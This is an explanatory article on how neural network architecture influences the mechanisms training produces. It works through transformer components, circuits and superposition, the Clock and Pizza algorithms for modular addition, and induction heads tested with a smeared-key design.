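# How architectural choices shape the mechanisms a neural network learns

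## Transformers, circuits and the evidence that a design choice matters

A neural network's architecture is its fixed design, which specifies the components it contains and how they connect. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the network performs well on its data. Together, the architecture and weights determine the mechanism, which is the computation the trained network uses to produce a given behaviour. Engineers choose the architecture, but the mechanism results from training, and more than one mechanism may fit the same data equally well.

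Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover a network's mechanisms from its weights and internal activity, much as a programmer reconstructs source code from a compiled program. Most studies take a finished model as given. A smaller group examines how the architecture influenced the mechanism, and whether engineers could choose designs whose mechanisms are easier to read or monitor. Much of this second group concerns the transformer, the architecture that researchers at Google introduced in 2017 and that now underlies almost every large language model.

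### One token through a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. In the text "Paris is the capital of", we can follow the last token, "of", through the model using the formulas in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026).

The embedding, a lookup table, turns the token "of" into a vector of numbers. In the simplest designs, the network then adds a second vector that depends only on the token's place in the text. The sum starts the token's residual stream, the running vector that every later layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. At any depth, the stream is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far, and it does no processing itself.

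Each layer then applies two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. It consists of several attention heads, and each head multiplies every token's stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The score between token i and token j is the match between one token's query and the other's key:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, where d is the length of the key vector.

The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the scores shifts more weight to the highest one, giving 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The head averages the value vectors with these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the stream of token i. If the query at "of" matches the key at "Paris", the head can carry information about Paris to the stream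 of "of", where the network can use it. In a decoder-only transformer, the type behind GPT, Claude and Gemini, a causal mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, so that no token receives information from the text after it.

The feed-forward block works on each token separately. It computes W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where x is the token's vector, the W's and b's are learned, and ReLU is a nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons. Without a nonlinearity, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix. Normalization rescales the vectors to keep training stable, typically by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the stream for the token "of" into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns those scores into probabilities.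 Training lowers the loss, which is high when the network gives the actual next token, such as "France", a low probability.

Designers vary nearly every part of this:

| Part | What designers vary |
|---|---|
| Position | Whether order enters as an added vector, a rotation of queries and keys, a penalty on distance, or not at all |
| Attention | How scores become weights, and what the keys may draw on |
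| Feed-forward block | Which nonlinearity the neurons use, and how many neurons there are |
| Normalization | Which formula it uses, and whether it comes before or after each block |
| Weights | How many of them may be nonzero |
| Depth | How many layers there are, and whether the network reuses them in a loop |
| Output | Whether predictions must pass through concepts that people have named |

### Circuits, ablation and superposition

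A circuit is the part of a trained network that carries out one behaviour. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formal definition, in which the network is a graph whose nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and a circuit is a subgraph that runs from input to output and suffices to produce the behaviour.

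Researchers find out what a behaviour depends on through ablation, in which they remove or freeze a component and measure what breaks. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses zero ablation, which replaces a component's signal with zero, and mean ablation, which replaces it with an average over 100 other prompts. The choice matters because the average keeps the signal at a typical level and removes only what varied with the input, whereas zero may be a value that later layers never received in training. According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), when researchers ablate the strongest induction head (a head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts what followed it), weaker heads can take over with almost no loss of accuracy. A small drop therefore does not prove that the component was unused. Engineers also use "ablation"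 for a different experiment, in which they train a network again with one design choice removed.

Superposition often makes it impossible to read a circuit neuron by neuron, with one meaning for each. In superposition, a network stores more features (properties of the input that the network represents) than it has neurons or dimensions, by letting the features overlap.

Suppose a network must pass three features through two dimensions and then recover them. It can give each feature an arrow in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two. To read a feature back, it measures how far the stored point lies along that feature's arrow. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the readings are 1, −½ and −½. The two false readings, called interference, are negative, so a ReLU sets them to zero and the network recovers 1, 0, 0 exactly. If the first two features are both active with value 1,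 the readings are ½, ½ and −1, and the ReLU leaves ½, ½, 0, half the correct values. The arrangement works well when features are rare enough that two seldom occur at once.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained two small networks that differed only in whether the output passed through a ReLU. With 20 features and five dimensions, the network without the ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The network with the ReLU did the same when features were common. As features became rarer, it began to represent extra ones, at first as pairs pointing in opposite directions. This single architectural change made a different solution possible, but only when features were rare enough. Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear what carries over from these toy networks to real ones.

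### Why equal loss does not imply equal mechanism

Loss depends only on a network's outputs, so two networks that give the same outputs have the same loss, whatever they compute in between. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact example with a four-unit network that has feedback loops and a chain that has none. Their outputs follow the same probabilities at the moment of response, so no number of input-output tests at that moment can tell them apart. Recording from one interior unit can distinguish them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

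Ordinary training produces such differences too. He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. They then replaced the activity of chosen hidden units with their activity from a run on a different sequence, and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. All 30 networks were 100% accurate, but the smallest set of units that passed this test in more than 90% of swaps contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

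They repeated the exercise on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from OpenAI, and on five models of the same architecture that other researchers had trained identically except for the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and other chance elements of a run. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". All six models were at least 98.9% accurate. GPT-2 small needed three heads to carry the answer, and each of the others needed two. With a stricter threshold of 95%, even among the five models that differed only in seed, some needed two heads and others needed three.

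The implications for mechanism are less certain. A small change can alter the number of heads above a threshold. In one of the language models, that number went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed the same. Circuits with different parts may also do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally distinct circuits with identical functions in Pythia, a family of research models, at sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters. A difference in parts is therefore a reason to test separately for a difference in computation.

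### What a design choice can change

The most direct effect an architectural choice can have is to make a computation impossible. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) worked out exactly which formal languages a transformer can recognize if it stores its numbers with fixed precision. The transformers they trained generalized perfectly to longer strings in those languages and consistently failed to do so in others.

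Sometimes a network design can perform a computation only if the network is unrealistically large. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared softmax attention with uniform attention, which gives every earlier token the same weight, on retrieval tasks they constructed with increasing size m. One softmax head solves these tasks with a width proportional to m. A uniform-attention transformer of depth D, with numbers of p bits, needs a width of at least the order of 2ᵐ/(D(p + m)), which nearly doubles each time m increases by one.

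More often, both designs can express a good solution, and the choice affects which solution training finds. Researchers call this preference an inductive bias. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a prior over functions, which favours some of the many that fit the data. Results on expressive power, meaning what a design could compute with the best possible weights, don't determine this preference. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers that receive filler tokens as extra working space. It proves that replacing softmax with a hard rule, which averages only the top-scoring tokens, doesn't change the set of computable functions. Extra width doesn't change it either, once the network has enough room to tell positions apart, but precision and depth do. This kind of equivalence guarantees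 only that suitable weights exist in both designs, and training may find them in only one.

The standard example of that gap is Parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits holds an even number of ones. Transformers with normalization can express it, but Altabaa and colleagues found that a four-layer transformer could not fit even its training examples. On strings of eight bits, training accuracy stayed between 49.7% and 59.1% across five seeds, where guessing gives about 50%. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) offer a reason in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*. They proved that a transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function that, for long inputs, has many strings on which flipping a single bit matters little. Parity is not such a function, because flipping any bit of any string changes its parity. The weights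 that compute Parity therefore fill a region of zero volume, which random initialization will practically never hit.

When a fixed-size network fails at a task, either it cannot express a solution or training did not find one, and researchers need a second experiment to tell which. Altabaa and colleagues ran such an experiment with transformers on the simple task of checking whether a graph contains a given edge. The transformers failed when they received feedback only on the final answer but learned the task when they received feedback on every edge, so the architecture could express a solution.

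Teney and colleagues changed only the transformer's nonlinearities, the curves inside its feed-forward and attention blocks. They adapted these curves to a task, using data held out from the training of the weights, then froze them and trained new networks from scratch. On a task of nested modular arithmetic, the standard transformer fitted its training data perfectly but still made errors on new examples, while the altered design solved both the training and the new examples. The standard design's errors therefore came from which of the possible fitting functions it learned. But most of the altered designs helped little on other tasks, and many did worse than the standard one.

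A design choice may also change when or where a solution forms without changing the solution a network eventually learns. In the same experiments, networks with the altered curves learned four-digit addition two to three times faster than the baseline. Changes in location are harder to attribute to a design because location also varies by chance. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite work by Rivière and Trott in which the attention heads most responsible for distinguishing word senses formed in different layers from seed to seed.

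Finally, a choice may change only how easily people can read the mechanism. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting every matrix that touches it would leave the network's behaviour exactly the same, so the stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning. Neurons are different because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, which can encourage features to align with individual neurons. A design that promotes this alignment could make the same computation far easier to follow, or it could change the computation, and greater legibility alone does not show which happened.

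### Grades of evidence

The best evidence that an architecture shaped a mechanism comes from training runs that differ in only one component, with the same data, the same training budget and several seeds for each version. Teney and colleagues come close to this, using six seeds and settings they had tuned for the baseline. But they measured speed and accuracy, so their results show a changed preference without identifying the circuit behind it.

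Comparisons between architectures need multiple random seeds because chance alone can determine which mechanism a network learns. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a three-layer transformer just wide enough to hold three rival circuits for the same task. Over several thousand seeds, the circuit it learned depended on the starting weights. (The experiment confined training to a seven-dimensional surface, so an ordinary network may behave less neatly.) A difference between two architectures means little unless it exceeds the variation across seeds within each. In *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026), a new 123-million-parameter design beat its rival at 30 checkpoints in a row on a single seed, but further runs showed that this seed was unusually lucky for one version and unusually unlucky for the other. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*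 (2026) reports 50 training runs for each of its smaller architectures but only five for the 12-layer one. Large models are rarely retrained many times, and cost is the obvious reason.

The criterion for success also matters. Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers with nine positional encodings at three sizes, using five seeds for each of the 27 configurations, and tested them on inputs up to eight times longer than those in training. No encoding was best on every task. They counted a task as solved if a single run succeeded, and one bracket-matching task met that criterion because of one seed of one configuration. That is good evidence that training can find a solution under that design, but not that it usually will.

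Comparisons of released models are weaker evidence, because two companies' models differ in data, size, tokenization and later training as well as in architecture. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) adds that available models are not a representative sample of possible ones, since commercial and research interests decided which of them exist. GPT-2 small and its five retrained counterparts share an architecture but differ in the number of heads that carry the answer, so someone comparing two released models of different design could easily attribute to the design a difference that came from the training recipe. Researchers can still use such comparisons to check whether an effect found in small controlled runs also appears at scale. But according to Biderman and colleagues, most circuit studies examine only one model, often at a single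 point in training.

Proofs about simplified transformers cover every possible setting of the weights, which no experiment can, but they hold only for the idealized model. Small details of that model can matter a great deal. Normalization divides by a standard deviation, and engineers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Kövér and colleagues proved that, with this constant, no transformer of the kind they study can compute a yes-or-no function with a fixed margin of confidence at every input length, unless the function always gives the same answer. In their experiments, transformers still reliably learned Majority, the task of deciding whether a string holds more ones than zeros. The two results are compatible because the proof concerns strings of unlimited length and the experiments used short ones.

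## Modular addition: attention strength selects between two algorithms

Modular addition works like a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 gives 2 because the count starts again at 12. Researchers often train small networks on this task because they can check every possible question and describe the solutions with school trigonometry. It is also one of the clearest cases of an architectural choice changing a learned mechanism. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers that differed in how far attention could depend on the input. Those with strong attention mostly learned one algorithm and those with weak attention mostly learned another, though all answered every test question correctly. Two papers in 2025 argued that the two algorithms are really the same.

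The networks received two numbers, a and b, each from 0 to 58, and had to give the remainder when a + b is divided by 59. Zhong and colleagues trained them on a random 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs and tested them on the rest. Their standard network was a one-layer transformer with a residual stream of 128 numbers, four attention heads, 512 ReLU neurons and no normalization. A second network was identical except that its heads always gave both tokens the same fixed weight.

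At the start of training, each number has a random embedding, so the network has no information that 3 comes before 4. By the end, the embeddings usually lay on several circles. On one circle, the number a sits at the point

(cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/59.

The whole number k is the circle's frequency. If k is 1, consecutive numbers are neighbours on the circle. If k is 17, adding 1 moves a point 17/59 of the way round. Adding 7 then moves it two full turns plus 1/59 of a turn, so numbers that differ by 7 are neighbours. A circle suits the task because a full turn leads back to the starting point, just as adding 59 does.

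### Clock multiplies and Pizza takes absolute values

The first algorithm, Clock, adds the two angles. On the 12-hour dial, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, where 2 is. Nanda and colleagues had already found this algorithm in a standard transformer.

The network stores coordinates and not angles, so it has to add the angles through the identities

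cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb).

It then scores each candidate answer c by multiplying the matching coordinates of the resulting point and the point for c, and adding the products. The score is cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

Every term in the two identities is a product of something computed from a and something computed from b. Attention can produce such products because a head multiplies each value vector by a weight that depends on both tokens. When the weights are fixed, the head can only add the two value vectors.

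The second algorithm, Pizza, starts from that sum. Half the sum is the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle, and its coordinates are

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The part in brackets depends only on a + b, so the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. On the dial, the midpoint of 8 and 6 lies at 210 degrees and the midpoint of 1 and 1 lies at 30 degrees, so they are on opposite sides of the centre, on the line for the answer 2. The lines for the different answers divide the disc into slices, hence the name.

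To get from the line to the answer, the network has to double the angle. Twice 210 degrees and twice 30 degrees both point to 60 degrees, the place of 2. Absolute values can do this approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| stays within 0.17 of cos 2t for every angle t. ReLU neurons can produce absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The score for candidate c is then approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

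Trained networks use more neurons than this two-term version. In a simpler network without attention, Zhong and colleagues counted 44 neurons serving a single circle, and the neurons' combined output closely matched the doubled angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) interprets the ReLU layer of Pizza networks as performing numerical integration. Each neuron computes the area of one rectangle under a trigonometric curve, and the sum of these areas approximates the integral.

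The extra factor in Pizza's score, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. For 8 + 6 on the dial it is |cos 30°|, or 0.87, so the correct answer 2 scores 0.87 and its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.75. For 1 + 7 it is |cos 90°|, or 0, because the two numbers are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre of the dial. Every candidate therefore scores zero. The same happens with 2 + 8 and 3 + 9, although their sums differ.

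### Several circles repair the failure

No two of 59 equally spaced points are exactly opposite, but the factor can still fall to 0.03, which is too small to be reliable. The network avoids this by using several circles, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The three main circles in the fixed-attention network had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 26, the factor is 0.03 on the first circle, 0.53 on the second and 0.34 on the third, so two circles still give a usable score.

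Zhong and colleagues tested this by deleting everything from the embeddings except chosen circles. With one circle, the fixed-attention network answered 32.8% of pairs correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the formula implies. With three circles, it reached 91.4%, while the standard network reached 100%.

Clock also benefits from several circles, but for a different reason. On the circle with frequency 17, an answer that is 7 too high is right next to the correct one and scores 0.994, while the correct answer scores 1. On the other two circles, the same wrong answer scores −0.62 and 0.19. Its total across the three circles is 0.56, compared with 3 for the correct answer.

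The fixed-attention network also formed a second set of circles on which every angle was doubled. On the 12-hour dial, doubling places both 1 and 7 at 60 degrees. The opposite direction is 240 degrees, where 8, the correct sum, sits on the original dial. Early in training, removing one of these extra circles lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%, but the finished network hardly depended on them. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the extra circles form to compensate for Pizza's weak pairs, and that weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights, later makes them unimportant.

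### Two measures that tell the algorithms apart

Both networks were fully accurate, so Zhong and colleagues needed measures of how each computed its answer. Gradient symmetry compares how a candidate answer's score responds to a small change in the embedding of a and to the same change in the embedding of b. Pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so both responses should be the same. Clock multiplies terms from a by terms from b, so the response to a change in one depends on the value of the other, and the two responses generally differ.

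Distance irrelevance is the average spread of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by the score's spread over all pairs. It is low in Pizza because the difference largely determines the score.

| Measure | Typical of Pizza | Typical of Clock | Fixed-attention network | Standard network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | Close to 100% | Well below 100% | 99.37% | 33.36% |
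| Distance irrelevance | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 1 | 0.17 | 0.85 |

They also compared the two score formulas with the fixed-attention network's output, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. The Clock formula is wrong for this network but still fits well because both formulas share the factor cos(w(a + b − c)). A researcher who had tried only the Clock formula might have accepted 75% as a decent fit with some noise.

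### Mixing learned attention with fixed attention

The two networks are the endpoints of a scale. To study what lies between them, Zhong and colleagues replaced each head's matrix of attention weights, M, with

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J,

where J is a matrix of ones and α, the attention rate, runs from 0 to 1. At α = 1 the transformer is a standard one, and at α = 0 the attention weights are constant. They trained many one-layer networks with random attention rates, first at a width of 128 and then at widths from 32 to 512.

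At width 128, networks with a low attention rate learned Pizza and those with a high rate learned Clock, with a sharp transition between them. The attention rate needed to learn Clock rose almost in proportion to the width. Zhong and colleagues' explanation is that widening a network gives its linear layers more capacity, while each attention weight remains a single number.

That explanation fits another of their results. After several tries at width 1,024 with full attention, they obtained a network with a gradient symmetry of 99.5% and a distance irrelevance of 0.156, which is clearly Pizza. A network that can multiply through attention therefore doesn't have to do so. At α = 0, attention can't supply these products, but at any α above zero both algorithms are possible in principle, and the attention rate changes which one training tends to reach. In one standard network, a Pizza-like pattern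 appeared early in training and then gradually disappeared.

The experiment is well designed. It varies one component (and then width) over many runs on the same task, and the transition also appeared when the researchers replaced ReLU with GELU (a smoothed version), gave the two inputs separate embeddings or added an equals sign to the input. But Zhong and colleagues kept only the runs that were fully accurate and had nearly perfect circular embeddings. Only 34.31% of the accurate one-layer networks met the second condition, as did 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08% of those with two, three and four layers. The rest had embeddings that looked like lines or looping three-dimensional curves, and the paper leaves their algorithms for later study. Starting weights also affected the outcome, and some networks may use Clock on one circle and Pizza on another.

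*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) offers an explanation for the odd shapes. Researchers plot embeddings along their principal components, the directions in which they vary most. If two of these directions belong to different frequencies, the plot shows a looping curve even though each frequency still has its own circle. In a network with frequencies 35, 25, 8 and 42, pairs of directions with the same frequency gave circles, and pairs with different frequencies gave loops. This explains the odd shapes better than it explains the 34.31%, because the filter checked each direction separately for a single clean wave. A direction with one frequency would pass whatever it was plotted against.

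### What the nonlinearity contributes

Pizza depends on absolute values, but a ReLU also has a linear part, since ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested which part matters. They trained an attention-free network to add modulo 23. It added the two inputs and passed the sum through 512 ReLU neurons. Each neuron learned a single frequency w, with an input weight for the number j proportional to cos(wj + φ) and an output weight for the answer c proportional to cos(wc + 2φ). The phase φ, which sets where the wave peaks, doubles between input and output, as the angle does in Pizza.

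They then changed the nonlinearity of the trained network without retraining it. Accuracy stayed at 100% when |x|, x² or x⁴ replaced ReLU, but fell to about 4%, chance level for 23 possible answers, with x or x³. The functions that work have the same value for x and −x, so they treat the two ends of a line through the centre alike, which works because both ends stand for the same sum. ReLU also contains a linear term, x/2, but its contributions cancel because the neurons' phases are spread evenly around the circle.

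With squaring, the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| becomes its square, and the scores have false peaks at 2a and 2b. For an idealized network that uses every frequency equally, He, Wang and colleagues proved that the peak at the correct answer is twice as high as each false peak when the two inputs differ, which is enough for the softmax to select that answer.

A network can be far smaller if its nonlinearity matches the task. Huang and Li (2025) proved in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* that two sine neurons are enough to compute the sum of m numbers modulo p, for any fixed m. A sine wave repeats, so it can perform the wrap-around by itself. A ReLU network of the same form needs at least (m − p)/(p + 2) neurons, or 16 for a thousand numbers modulo 59. For two numbers the bound is negative, so it sets no useful minimum. In their experiments, sine networks stayed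 almost perfectly accurate on sums much longer than those in training, while ReLU networks fell to chance.

The choice between ordinary nonlinearities also affects when a network generalizes. Networks trained on part of the table often fit the training pairs long before they answer new ones correctly, a delay called grokking. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports a 4.32-fold advantage for GELU over ReLU on modular addition and a 3.82-fold advantage on modular multiplication, with large variation among the ReLU runs. Zhong and colleagues found a similar split between Clock and Pizza with both nonlinearities, so a nonlinearity can change when a network generalizes without changing which algorithms it can learn.

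*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) treats uniform attention as a deliberate design choice, because a plain sum of the inputs is enough for this task. It reports that its architectural changes eliminated the memorization phase.

Squaring neurons can also produce products, since an input of u + v gives an output of u² + 2uv + v². *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) analyses a two-layer network without attention that learns modular addition using such neurons.

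Even ReLU neurons can produce Clock's score if they can treat the two inputs differently. In a construction from *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), each neuron has independent random phases φ₁ for a and φ₂ for b, and its output weight has the phase φ₁ + φ₂. Averaged over all phases, the score is proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), with no factor that depends on a − b. The probability of a correct answer tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows.

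This helps explain a side experiment by Zhong and colleagues, who compared two networks without attention. A one-hidden-layer network that received the two embeddings side by side had very high distance irrelevance, as Clock does, while an otherwise similar network that received their sum behaved quite differently. High distance irrelevance alone therefore does not show that attention has multiplied anything. It may only mean that the neurons respond to the two inputs with different phases.

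### Whether Clock and Pizza are one algorithm

McCracken and colleagues argue that all these networks use the same strategy, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem covers moduli that factor into numbers with no common divisor greater than 1, such as 91 = 7 × 13. Suppose a sum has remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits the sum to 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 on both lists is 10. One can therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately, then finding the number below 91 that fits both results.

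Because 59 is prime, it has no such factors, but a wave can produce something similar. A neuron with frequency 17 responds almost equally to numbers that are 7 apart, so it is active for a set such as c − 14, c − 7, c, c + 7 and c + 14, and most active for c. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Another frequency gives a different set around the same answer, and adding the scores singles out the number that belongs to all the sets. This is why, in the example with three circles, the answer that was 7 too high did well on one circle and poorly on the other two.

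They estimate that the number of frequencies a network needs grows with the logarithm of the modulus n. Under one choice of assumptions, log n randomly chosen frequencies (about four when n is 59) have an even chance of scoring the correct answer above every wrong one by at least 15% of the maximum score. The derivation uses approximations, but the number of frequencies they counted in trained networks of each type also followed a logarithmic curve, over moduli into the thousands. When they replaced each first-layer neuron with a fitted sum of two waves, one in a and one in b, networks with fixed attention, learned attention and no attention all kept their full accuracy across a large range of training settings.

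The Chinese Remainder account is compatible with both Clock and Pizza, which McCracken and colleagues describe as circuits that can differ greatly while implementing the same abstract plan. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, likewise cites Clock and Pizza as two solutions and the Chinese Remainder account as unifying them.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, arguing that Clock, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, does not occur naturally in trained networks. They start from the input to a first-layer neuron, cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂). If the two phases are equal, this input depends only on the midpoint of a and b, and the inputs to all neurons of one frequency form a flat disc, as in Pizza. If the phases are independent, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring, which keeps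 the positions of a and b separate. They prove that under these conditions the circle that Clock needs cannot appear at this stage.

They then examined trained networks, including Zhong and colleagues' published Clock and Pizza networks. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation within the frequency they examined, which indicates a disc. Networks that received the embeddings side by side needed four dimensions, which indicates a torus.

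In a larger comparison, they trained 703 networks of each architecture and recorded which input pair activated each neuron most. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, fixed and learned attention were 0.034 apart. The side-by-side networks were 0.20 from fixed attention and 0.17 from learned attention. On this evidence, whether a network adds its inputs or keeps them apart affects the first-layer representation much more than whether its attention is fixed or learned.

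The same paper contains evidence that some difference remains. The gap of 0.034 is small but statistically significant. On Zhong and colleagues' gradient symmetry, fixed and learned attention were 0.775 apart. The paper's table labels this a very strong difference, although its text calls the two very close under all metrics. Some neurons in the networks with learned attention also carried a wave in a + b, which a sum of separate waves in a and b does not contain. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that these networks use attention as a weak nonlinearity, which implies that attention does multiply, but less than a pure Clock would require. The comparison also isn't perfectly controlled, because the networks with learned attention were trained with three times the learning rate and 25 times the weight decay.

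Whether the mechanisms are different therefore depends on the level of description. All the networks compute the same function, and their overall plan is the same: they combine several frequencies to isolate one answer. In the first layer, fixed and learned attention produce nearly the same disc. They differ in how much multiplication attention performs and in how the scores vary with a − b. Even a given level may have more than one correct description. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) enumerated the candidate explanations for very small networks trained on logical functions and found that several algorithms could match the same network's internal states.

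The more detailed description is more useful for predicting a network's failures. When Zhong and colleagues left each network with a single circle, the fixed-attention network failed on pairs of inputs nearly opposite each other on the circle, while the standard network's accuracy did not depend on the difference between the inputs. The Chinese Remainder account fits both networks equally well, so it gives no reason to expect that contrast.

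## Induction heads: letting keys see the previous token

A language model has to use patterns that appear for the first time in its prompt, whereas a network that adds modulo 59 can store everything it needs in its weights. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" twice, "Dursley" is a good guess after the next "Mrs", even if the name never occurred in the training data. Attention heads that make such guesses are called induction heads. A standard transformer normally needs two layers of attention to build one, because a key in the first layer describes only a single token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) let each key describe the previous token as well, which gave a one-layer transformer an ability that ordinary one-layer transformers lack. Many later designs contain a similar shortcut, and some also need less training data.

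### Two heads in two layers

An induction head helps a model predict B after the sequence A B … A. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from B to the A just before it and records in B's residual stream that B follows A. In a later layer, the key at B includes this information, so it matches the induction head's query at the final A, and the head attends mostly to B. The value at B carries B's identity, which the head uses to raise the score of B as the next token. This works for any A and B, so Olsson and colleagues detect induction heads by running a model on repeated sequences of random tokens.

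A single layer lacks the information to do this, because the key at B is computed from B's own embedding and contains nothing about A. The final A could attend to the first A instead, whose key is easy to match, but the causal mask hides B from that position, so the value there cannot contain information about B. A's identity therefore has to be copied to B's position before the final A's query is matched against the keys.

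A wide one-layer network can get around this by gathering most of the context at one position and processing it in the feed-forward block. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much width this takes on a task of copying 500 tokens. One layer needed a width of at least 128, while a width of 16 was enough for two layers.

Interventions on trained networks support the two-head account. In a replication published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the attention of a previous-token head with a rule that always attends to the previous token. The rule recovered 99% of the loss difference that ablating the head causes. A simple matching rule for the induction head recovered about 65%, and another 10% when it could also match two preceding tokens, so the textbook description covers most but not all of what that head does. *What needs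 to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that cutting the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output, while leaving the second layer's activity intact, lowered accuracy by only 0.01 points, to 99.98%. The trained network therefore hardly used the first layer's direct output.

### Induction heads and in-context learning appear together

Olsson and colleagues investigated whether induction heads explain in-context learning, meaning that a model predicts late tokens better than early ones because it has more context. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) to about 0.4 in a short window early in training, and induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models showed no such jump and formed no induction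 heads.

As expected, the model became better at completing "Dursleys" in the opening of a Harry Potter book. It became worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

Induction heads may not cause the change that coincides with their appearance. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the network may learn at that moment to combine layers in general, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible. One-layer models would have none of these mechanisms. The timing is also weaker evidence for the large models, which had only 14 or 15 snapshots from training.

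### Smeared keys

To test the connection, they changed the architecture. In the "smeared key" design, each head has one extra learned number, α, and the key for token j becomes

k′ⱼ = σ(α)·kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))·kⱼ₋₁,

where σ squeezes α into the range from 0 to 1. The first token keeps its ordinary key. If σ(α) is 1, the head is a standard one. If it is 0, the key at B is simply the key of A. The final A can then find B by searching for a token like itself, and since the values are not mixed, the head still copies B. One head in one layer now does the work of two.

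Olsson and colleagues trained one-layer and two-layer smeared-key transformers, each with a width of 768 and 12 heads per layer, on about 10 billion tokens. They trained an ordinary counterpart to each model in the same way. The one-layer smeared model showed the sudden improvement in in-context learning, but its ordinary counterpart never did. The two-layer smeared model showed it earlier than its counterpart.

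This is better evidence than the shared timing, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the effect changed as they had predicted. It also weakens the rival explanation, because a one-layer model gained the ability once its keys could include the previous token, even though it has no second layer to combine with the first.

Smearing lets every head use the previous token for any purpose, so it may help with more than induction. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for the large improvement, but they rate the experiment as weak evidence for large models, where other mechanisms may contribute. They have more direct evidence for small models without feed-forward blocks, where ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

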